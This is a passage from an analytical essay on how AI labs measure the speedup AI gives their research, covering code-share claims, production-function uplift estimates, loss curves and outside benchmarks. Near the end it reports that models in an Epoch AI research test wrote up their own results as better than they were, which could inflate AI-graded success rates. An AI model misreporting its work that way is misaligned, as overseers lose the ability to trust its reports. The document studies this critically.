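Readers can't compare the two companies' rates directly. If agents finish 60 of 100 tasks but need correction on 33 of those 60, the success rate is 60% if corrected tasks count as successes and 27% if they don't. Within one company, the rate can rise because researchers have learned which tasks to give agents, or fall because they have started assigning more ambitious ones. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

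Another of Anthropic's measures depends even more on an AI judge. The company picked 129 moments from research sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the human had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview was judged better 64% of the time in April.

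Anthropic chose moments when the human could have done better, so it says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of judgment. In a footnote, it reports a second test on 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong. The models won only about 20% of the time in that test, which is some evidence that the judge doesn't simply prefer text written by Claude.

The second test also shows how much the result depends on the choice of moments. If one moment in ten were like the first set and the rest were like the second, Mythos Preview would beat the human about 24% of the time. The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because both models faced the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so the sampling error on each percentage is about eight or nine points either way.

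### Who wrote the code

According to Anthropic's June essay, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

According to a footnote, the figure of 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have given publicly includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production, the code that the company's systems run on. The Decoder used the higher figure in its headline and the lower one in its text. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its system for attributing code has gaps, and because the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include some that other software generated.

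Readers can partly check the 80% figure against the company's figure for merged code. If the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining fifth is 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that engineers are writing that much more by hand, especially when one employee told the company they had written no code for about five months. More likely, Claude's true share is well above 80%, or automatic tools produce much of the rest. The calculation is rough because the two figures cover slightly different periods and a typical engineer may not match the company average.

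The essay gives two baselines for the eightfold rise, 2021–2025 in the introduction and 2024 in the main text. Anthropic says output per engineer was constant through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the 2021–2025 average should be higher than the 2024 figure. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, eight times the 2024 figure would be 6.7 times the five-year average. Perhaps the introduction means the years up to the start of 2025.

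The figure also depends on whom the company counts. The text refers to engineers, while the chart shows code per person. If Claude enables managers and scientists to merge code for the first time, their lines raise the total. Code per engineer would then rise even if the engineers' own work had not changed, while code per person who merged something could fall.

Press reports can make it harder to tell what a percentage is a share of. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, handles 275 million commits (saved changes) a week, and that Claude Code produces 4.5% of public commits, or 2.6 million a week. But 4.5% of 275 million is about 12 million, so the figures agree only if public commits number about 58 million a week, roughly a fifth of the total, or if the figures come from different dates.

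### Google's 75%

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), the share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025. In October, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited the April figure.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* that Pichai described the code as AI-generated and approved by engineers. That description doesn't specify what counts as generated. A company could include a line that an engineer began and an autocomplete tool finished, or one that an agent wrote and an engineer changed. EconoTimes contrasts Google's figure with a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42%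 of their code in 2025. The Sonar figure is lower despite its broader definition, but it covers different people and an earlier period, and it relies on estimates.

Even with a perfect definition, AI's share of code would not show how much code Google produces. A rise from 25% to 75% could mean that total output had tripled while engineers wrote the same amount by hand, or that total output had stayed the same while engineers wrote a third as much as before.

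By October, Pichai no longer thought the share of code written by AI was very relevant. He said Google now tracks productivity and quality instead (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). Those measures are closer to what matters, and a share that has reached 75% has little room left to rise. But productivity and quality are harder to define, so Google's claims may become more relevant and also harder for outsiders to check.

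### What an auditor could confirm

An auditor with full access to the logs could confirm some of these figures almost completely, but for others could confirm only that the company had applied its own rules correctly.

| Figure | What the logs can settle | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Agents' running time | Whether waiting counts, and how many hours people worked |
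| $600 and $7,000 a day | Tokens and list prices | Who is a "researcher" |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Jobs launched | What counts as one experiment, and who is active |
| Eight times as much code | Lines merged | Who is in the denominator, and which baseline to use |
| 75% or 80% of code written by AI | Lines that carry an agent's label | Authorship of edited, unlabeled or automatic code |
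| Tokens by type of work | Total tokens | The category of each piece of work |
| Success rates | Number of sessions | Success, difficulty and which sessions to exclude |
| Better next step in 64% of cases | The judge's recorded verdicts | Which moments to test, and whether the judge is right |

The first four are the closest to hard information. Their denominators are harder to verify than their counts, but a company can fix that by publishing a definition and keeping to it. For example, if OpenAI assumes each employee works eight hours a day but they work ten, its agents run for about 2.5 hours per hour of human labor instead of 3.1.

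Attribution is harder to verify, because an agent and a person often work on the same line of code. Success graded by an AI is even harder to verify. An auditor could rerun the classifier and get the same answers, but this would only show that the classifier was consistent, not that it was correct. To test whether it was correct, people who understood the work would have to grade a random sample of sessions without seeing the classifier's grades.

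Individual success stories often mix these kinds of evidence. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. Logs could confirm both numbers, but not the estimate by the engineer in charge that a person would have needed four years for the work. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that reports of AI's contributions are biased toward successes, which makes it hard to generalize from them.

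### Raising a figure without a false entry

A company could increase every one of these figures while keeping its logs completely accurate:

- **Agent-workdays:** leave agents running overnight on unimportant jobs, or use a slower model that takes longer over the same work.
- **Dollars of tokens:** give simple questions to the most expensive model. A developer also sets its own list prices.
- **Experiments:** count each setting in a series of tests separately, and include runs that crashed.
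- **Merged code:** accept longer programs, generate more tests, and copy old code instead of reusing it.
- **AI's share of code:** have an agent reformat what people wrote, so that the log names the agent as the latest author.
- **Tokens by type of work:** have agents write long plans that nobody reads, which would make planning look more automated.
- **Success rates:** split long jobs into easy pieces, or treat more of the failures as unclear.
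- **Next-step comparisons:** choose moments when the researcher had made a more obvious mistake.

Most of these could happen without anyone intending to mislead. Engineers may accept longer code because an agent writes it quickly, and running many small experiments can be good practice. The danger is greater when a company rewards the activity it counts. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google in some cases links employees' use of AI tools to their performance reviews. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code. That removes one motive for padding, but Claude may still write more code than a person would.

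Real improvements can lower the same figures. If OpenAI's agents became twice as fast and did the same work, they would use half as many agent-workdays. An engineer who replaced a thousand lines with a hundred better ones might add almost nothing to the count of merged code. Activity counts are therefore unreliable even as upper limits on how much AI helps.

OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and notes that they miss some agent use. It expects overall progress to lag behind the individual metrics because of bottlenecks such as computing power. It still considers the measurements consistent with many employees' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

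### Logs that nobody outside can see

So far the auditor is hypothetical. Outsiders see only charts and totals, so even the most exact counts are soft information for them. They can't tell, for example, whether a company changed its counting rules halfway through.

The company also chooses which logs to mention. In November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI agents now control part of the lab's computing power and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. Faisal (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the lab has not said how large that part is. The lab's systems presumably record which jobs the agents start, so it could calculate the share. Without that figure, Kavukcuoglu's statement could describe a small trial or a large part of the lab's research.

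Showing the log to an outsider would help only if she could be confident it was complete. A company could show her only true entries and still mislead her, by selecting the best three months or deleting failed sessions before she arrived. She would need records that reveal later changes, or access to the systems while they were running. She could then recalculate the 3.1 from the raw entries and the counting rule, and OpenAI would have hard information about how long its agents run.

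## From code volume to research speed: the calculation in between

Even if an auditor confirmed that Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, anyone using that count to estimate the speed of research would still have to assume how much research depends on code, how useful the extra code is, and how much a lab gains when its researchers get more done. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, did such a calculation in July 2026.

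### From eight times the code to an uplift of 2.83

Economists use a *production function* to calculate how much output a given mix of inputs will produce. Kwa starts with a simple and common one, the Cobb-Douglas function. Let *c* be the amount of code a researcher produces and *o* the amount of everything else, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. If coding took up a share *p* of her time before AI, her research output is

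*Y* = *c*ᵖ × *o*¹⁻ᵖ.

Kwa sets *p* at one half, roughly the median of the values people tell him are reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with code. Each doubling of code then raises research output by about 41%. Eight times the code is three doublings, so the researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83, which is her researcher uplift.

The result depends heavily on *p*. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding took up 30% of her time and 4.3 if it took up 70%. Kwa says he is very unsure of the share and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

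### Why a more general function gives almost the same answer

Cobb-Douglas also includes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa checks this with a more general function, in which the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, can take any constant value:

*Y*ʳ = *p* × *c*ʳ + (1 − *p*) × *o*ʳ, where *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

If σ is zero, more code is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa. If σ is high, one can easily replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1.

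With eight times the code, σ hardly affects the uplift. Suppose σ is 0.5, so that code is of limited use without other work. A researcher who can code faster will then shift time to other work, and coding will fall from 50% of her time to 17%. To produce eight times as much code in that time, she must code about 23 times as fast, which gives an uplift of 2.75.

Now suppose σ is 2. She will spend more time on coding, because it has become the quickest way to get results. Kwa's equations reduce to an uplift of *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and a rise in code of *g*²/*U*, where *g* is how many times faster she codes. If the rise in code is eightfold, *g* is 4.8, the uplift is 2.91, and she spends 83% of her time coding.

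The amount of code people write reflects both how fast they code and how much time they think coding deserves, and here the two effects nearly cancel, so Kwa prefers a count of code to a measure of coding speed. If we knew only that she coded eight times as fast, the same two values of σ would give uplifts of 2.2 and 4.5.

The close agreement is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code had risen 64-fold, the uplift would be 3.8 with a σ of 0.5 and 17 with a σ of 2. As Anthropic's engineers produce more code, we will therefore be able to infer less about their uplift from the count.

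If σ were zero, a sensible researcher would at most double her code, however fast she became at coding. Kwa concludes that code and other work can't be such strict complements. But someone confident that they nearly are could instead conclude from the same figure that engineers are writing a lot of code that does little for research.

Kwa also tries a version in which AI helps less with important code. For example, if AI made routine code 27 times faster to write, it would make important code only three times faster. The uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of the code was routine before AI.

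### Old tasks, new tasks and value

By Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends half her time coding can finish her usual work at most twice as fast, yet Kwa gives her an uplift of 2.83. Kwa's figure is higher because Kwa assumes she can use the time she saves to write more code.

In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes three quantities that people call uplift. *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster someone with AI could do the work she would have done without it. *Uplift on new tasks* is how much longer the work she does now would take without AI. *Uplift in value* is how much more her work is worth with AI, allowing for the change in what she does.

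Suppose a researcher spends twenty hours a week coding and twenty on everything else, and AI now lets her code eight times as fast. The work that used to fill her week now takes 22.5 hours, so her uplift on old tasks is 1.8. If she keeps coding for twenty hours, she does work in a week that would have taken 180 hours without AI, so her uplift on new tasks is 4.5. Her uplift in value, under a Cobb-Douglas model, is 2.83. In METR's own example, an engineer codes only twice as fast, and the three figures are much closer, at 1.33, 1.5 and 1.41. The figures move further apart as AI gets better at coding, so it matters more which one a company means.

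In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that uplift in value lies between the other two if people divide their time in the best way and doubling every task would double the total value. People may not meet the first condition, because they may misjudge how much AI helps with a task or use AI partly to learn how to use it.

Uplift on new tasks, such as building a website that nobody would have built by hand, can exceed uplift in value by any factor. METR's researchers call such projects "Cadillac tasks". Some of the developers in METR's second trial said that once they had agents, they switched to tasks that suited AI.

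### Longer code and less useful code

Kwa's uplift of 2.83 depends on a line of code in 2026 being worth as much as a line in 2024. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57, and Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 gives an adjusted increase of 4.4 times, and an uplift of 2.1. The ends of the interval would give uplifts of 2.6 and 1.8.

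Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's figure by more than about a factor of two. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. He thinks the newer models are not much wordier than the ones before them, so most of the later rise should be real. The argument is reasonable, but Kwa also notes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it grow longer.

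Other code works but contributes little. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Such code must have some value if people spend their time sensibly, but the minimum this implies is very low. If a researcher thinks it is worth spending an hour with AI on a tool that would take 25 hours to build by hand, then the tool must be worth at least an hour of her main work. Each of those 25 hours would then be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of her main work.

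Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems are larger than Kwa allows. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The uplift would then be 1.6, close to the 1.55 that Greenblatt guessed in April for Mythos Preview. Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric.

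Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. His calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, which would raise the figure. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as productive, for instance, a figure of 2.83 would become 3.2.

### From researchers to the whole lab

Faster researchers still need computing power for their experiments. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that the speed of research is roughly proportional to

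labor⁰·⁵⁵ × computing power⁰·⁴⁵.

If researchers work 2.83 times as fast and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 2.83⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.77. For research to go twice as fast, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

| Assumption about the new code | Rise in useful code | Researcher uplift | Overall research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
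| 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times as long, and half nearly worthless (Rush) | About 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Needed for an overall doubling | 12.4 | 3.5 | 2 |

Greenblatt chose his exponents by judgment, and he considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible too. With those, the 1.77 in the top row would become 1.4 or 2.1. If the share of time spent coding also varies from 30% to 70%, and the increase in useful code from 2.5-fold to 8-fold, the overall speedup could be from about 1.1 to 2.8. The extremes are unlikely, because several assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the same audited count is compatible with any speedup in that range.

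Historical data has not settled the values of the exponents. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well labor can replace computing power in research. The two versions of their model gave divergent results.

The table covers the speed of research, which is only one source of better models. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. On that basis, a research speedup of 1.77 makes capabilities improve about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the rate of capability progress requires an uplift of 5.3. Anthropic's threshold concerns capability progress, so 5.3 is a better figure to compare with it than the 3.5 that Kwa uses.

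Growth in computing power would also speed up research. Kwa points out that if computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of 2.

### Bottlenecks

The economist Brad DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, quotes figures from John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* on how AI has affected programmers' output. Programmers created or edited almost 300% more files and submitted 150% more work for review, but full software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase. A company could describe the same change as a factor of almost 4, 2.5 or 1.3, depending on which measure it chose. These figures are for software products, and the gain may shrink by more or less in research.

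Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code, and that staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Kwa's basic calculation leaves out these limits because it assumes that extra code takes no time away from other work.

Suppose our researcher used to spend two of her twenty non-coding hours reviewing code, and that AI has not made review any faster. If she writes eight times as much code, she needs sixteen hours to review it, which leaves four hours for the other work she used to spend eighteen on. By the Cobb-Douglas formula, her uplift is √(8 × 4/18), or 1.3. She would do better to write 4.4 times as much code as before. That would take about eleven hours of coding and nine of review, leaving twenty for everything else, and her uplift would be 2.2.

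Anthropic's automated reviewer, which checks proposed code changes, should ease this problem. The company estimates that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, but it doesn't report how much of its engineers' time still goes to review.

### When staff know the company publishes the count

If our researcher knew that her company published its code count, she might choose the week with eight times the code over the one with 4.4 times, even though she would get less research done. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target.

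It would also undermine Kwa's reasoning. He can infer the value of code from its quantity only because he assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. If they write code to raise a count, or because coding with an agent is fun, he can't infer its value this way.

Engineers wrote most of the code behind the eightfold figure before Anthropic published it in June 2026, though they may have known that the company was tracking the count. Later figures in the same series will deserve more suspicion, especially if investors and journalists start to follow them.

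### Data that would narrow the range

Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty about code without revealing how it trains its models. It could have an AI model delete every unnecessary line from samples of its 2024 and 2026 code, check that the programs still worked, and publish how much of each sample was left. It could also say how much of the new code is for research, since code for a commercial product may be valuable to the company without speeding up its research.

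Records of how staff divide their time would help even more. Comparing their current coding time with their coding time before AI would give an estimate of σ. The earlier share, *p*, is more important because it has such a large effect on the result, but it is harder to recover. Calendars and editing logs from 2024 might give a rough estimate.

Estimating the exponents for labor and computing power requires financial data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the standard result that if a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's share of the budget equals its exponent. For instance, if staff accounted for a third of a lab's research spending, the exponent for labor would be one third, and an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of only 1.4.

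Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask labs to publish what they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI models for research. They found no data on the last of these. OpenAI did report in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect other work, or from 0.3% to 30%, which would leave much less computing power for experiments.

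An easier option is to ask managers by what factor their progress would increase with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both. Under Greenblatt's exponents, the answers should be about 1.46, 1.37 and 2. If managers instead answered 1.1, 1.1 and 2, increasing one input would help little without increasing the other, and his formula would be wrong. The comparison is imperfect because Greenblatt's labor term refers to faster researchers, while the question is about more researchers.

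Managers could also be wrong, just as their staff may have misjudged their own productivity. To avoid relying on anyone's opinion, a lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest reducing the cost by varying AI labor instead of human labor. In a July note about the paper, METR (2026) says the most uncertain relationship in the calculation is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. An experiment that varied AI labor would measure part of that effect directly, but the lab would still need a way to measure each team's progress.

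## Results that outsiders can measure for themselves

If AI is speeding up a lab's research, the lab's models should improve faster. Outsiders can test released models and look up public records without relying on the company's logs or its employees' impressions. They plot the results against time and check whether the line gets steeper. A steeper line shows that progress has sped up, but attributing the change to AI requires further evidence.

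### Looking for a bend in the line

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmark scores into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 150, so the index rose by roughly 17 points a year. If that pace doubled, the best models would be only about four points above the old trend after three months, and one unusually good model could produce the same gap. The gap would be clear after a year, when it reached 17 points, so this kind of test detects an acceleration late.

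A line with a bend always fits past results at least as well as a straight one, even if the bend is due to chance. To account for this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each one predicted the following six months. It then repeated the process, adding one more result each time.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Two straight lines usually fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and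 Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which it often can't do in research. The speed-up also began in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The clearest acceleration in the public record therefore seems to have come mainly from a new way of training models.

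The same thing may have happened again at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responds to METR's assessment of Anthropic by splitting the index by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speedup, but nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup couldn't be the effect of reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

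The public data is too sparse to show how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. METR tentatively attributed most of it to AI, but its reasons are redacted, so readers can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation.

### Tasks measured in human hours

METR's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5. METR hired programmers and timed them on the tasks, so the scale has a concrete meaning that most benchmark scores lack.

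To measure a model this way, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, or 3.7 doublings. If time horizons double every six months, the interval covers almost two years of progress.

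METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and longer ones are expensive to add. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find a programmer who was free for a month. METR added much longer tasks in its November update, but measurement is still getting harder, as Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title. Scores are least certain for the newest models, which is where a recent acceleration would first show up.

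### Discoveries outside the labs

AI may also speed up work outside the companies that build it. In August 2026, METR used AI agents to collect and analyze more than twenty public records of discoveries, looking for changes in slope around January. METR warned that mistakes probably remained.

Reports of security flaws in software rose most sharply. The last column of the table compares the annual rate in 2026 with 2025.

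| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | About 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | About 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | About 2.5 times |

The number of security flaws people find depends on how hard they look, and many organizations spent heavily on the search in 2026. The number of serious flaws generally rose less than the number of others. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10% in the first half of the year, while the number of all reported flaws rose by 45%. Attackers may use a flaw long after it is discovered, so the first figure may still rise toward the second.

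METR found some acceleration in mathematics, but had trouble measuring it. Researchers posted 377 new combinatorics papers in January and 743 in July, but a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions. METR considered this weak evidence, because such lists are short and solutions are rare.

None of the seven records of optimization, such as the strength of the chess program Stockfish or the speed of the commercial solver Gurobi, showed a comparable change by August. This is the most relevant result for research acceleration, because much of AI research consists of making training more efficient. METR found it somewhat puzzling, since AI systems had already beaten individual records. People may have spent less on optimization than on finding security flaws, AI may be worse at optimization, or AI labs may be finding efficiency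 gains and keeping them secret.

One of the seven, the NanoGPT speedrun, is a public contest in work close to the labs' own. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. They publish their code, so anyone with the same hardware can rerun and time it. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half.

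By August, five records credited an AI agent. A METR researcher had classified the first four with Claude's help and rated none of them a deep idea, but recent human records looked much the same. One agent found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

Even this record doesn't show how much AI contributed. It omits failed attempts, and nobody knows how much people guided the agents or what the agents cost to run. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and has been steadier since, possibly because entrants began using AI without mentioning it. Also, methods that help a tiny model may fail on a large one.

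### OpenAI's loss history

The NanoGPT contest measures *pretraining loss*, which AI companies had mostly kept secret for their own models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The result is a *base model*, which developers later train to reason and to follow instructions. To calculate the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the base model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

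On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives several of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". The geometric mean of the probabilities that the models gave to the correct tokens therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

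Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), fitted two connected straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing power.

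The ratio of seven is less certain than the change in slope, because the old slope is so close to zero that small changes to it have a large effect on the ratio. With the same recent slope, an old slope of 0.016 would give a ratio of 10, and one of 0.039 would give 4. METR also gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

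The old trend was also uneven. The drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 equals three and a half years of decline on METR's line. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, had almost the same loss as GPT-4. The ratio therefore compares a burst of progress with an average taken largely over a plateau.

A lab's published results can plateau and then improve quickly even if its research proceeds at a constant pace. Suppose a lab's discoveries lower the loss it could achieve by 0.005 every month, but for two years it trains no large model that uses them. If it then puts all of its discoveries into new models over the next six months, its published loss will stay flat for two years and then fall by 0.15 in half a year.

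gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks something like this happened at OpenAI and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years, so it also had unused computing power to catch up with. gw doesn't claim to know that this is the right explanation, but considers it the one that others have to beat.

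### Why a series is worth more than an adjective

This argument was possible only because OpenAI published numbers. If it had said only that its pretraining was improving "dramatically", nobody could have calculated a slope, noticed the plateau or matched the burst to a particular model. The numbers also make it harder for OpenAI to present 2025 as a year of rapid pretraining progress, and readers will expect its next models to appear on the same scale. Publishing a false number would also carry more legal risk than using a vague adjective.

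Publishing also had a downside for OpenAI. Pachocki writes that the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. That downside alone doesn't make the numbers credible, because OpenAI also had good news to report. It published the series after the loss had started to fall quickly, not during the plateau.

Outsiders still have to take every value on trust. They have neither the base models nor the test code, so they can't recalculate the losses or confirm that OpenAI kept the test code out of the training data. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI calls the sample small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

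OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If a model's total loss over a file of 1,000 tokens is 900, its loss per token is 0.90. If a new method splits the same file into 900 tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter than it was, but it couldn't explain a burst that began two years later.

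After OpenAI's release, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saying he was "responding in kind". According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic had no comparable plateau. The two companies used different test data, so readers can't compare their loss levels. Still, both companies had said little about their pretraining before they published years of results within two weeks of each other.

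### What the loss leaves out

Loss measures only the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index. At 17 points a year, that difference is more than a year of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can download open-weight models and test them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that when the loss of base models stays the same, the reasoning models built on them still improve on the capabilities index 52% as fast as the best open-weight models, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the leading companies' models behave similarly, but if they do, a constant loss could hide about half the usual rate of progress.

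The opposite happened in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own version showed a matching acceleration. Techkoll describes a hypothesis that three METR researchers published on December 5 to explain this. Models also differ in how well they use long answers, and the benchmarks behind both indexes let them write a lot. An improvement in that skill can raise a model's score without changing its loss, so the two measures needn't speed up at the same time.

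Someone could therefore choose a figure of seven to make OpenAI's progress in 2026 look dramatic or a figure of one to make it look modest, but neither figure measures overall research speedup.

### Can models do research on their own?

Outsiders can also give a model a research problem and judge the result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods.

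In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. METR's November update included similar tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful.

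These tests are small, but they are all evidence against the idea that AI can already run research by itself. They don't contradict OpenAI's claim to have a research intern, since an intern works under human direction. They also provide little evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because an agent that does all the engineering for a poor study could still save weeks for a researcher with a better idea.

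The overstated write-ups could also inflate the companies' internal figures. If an AI classifier judges success partly from the agent's own reports, it may count some of these failures as successes.

### What else could have bent the line

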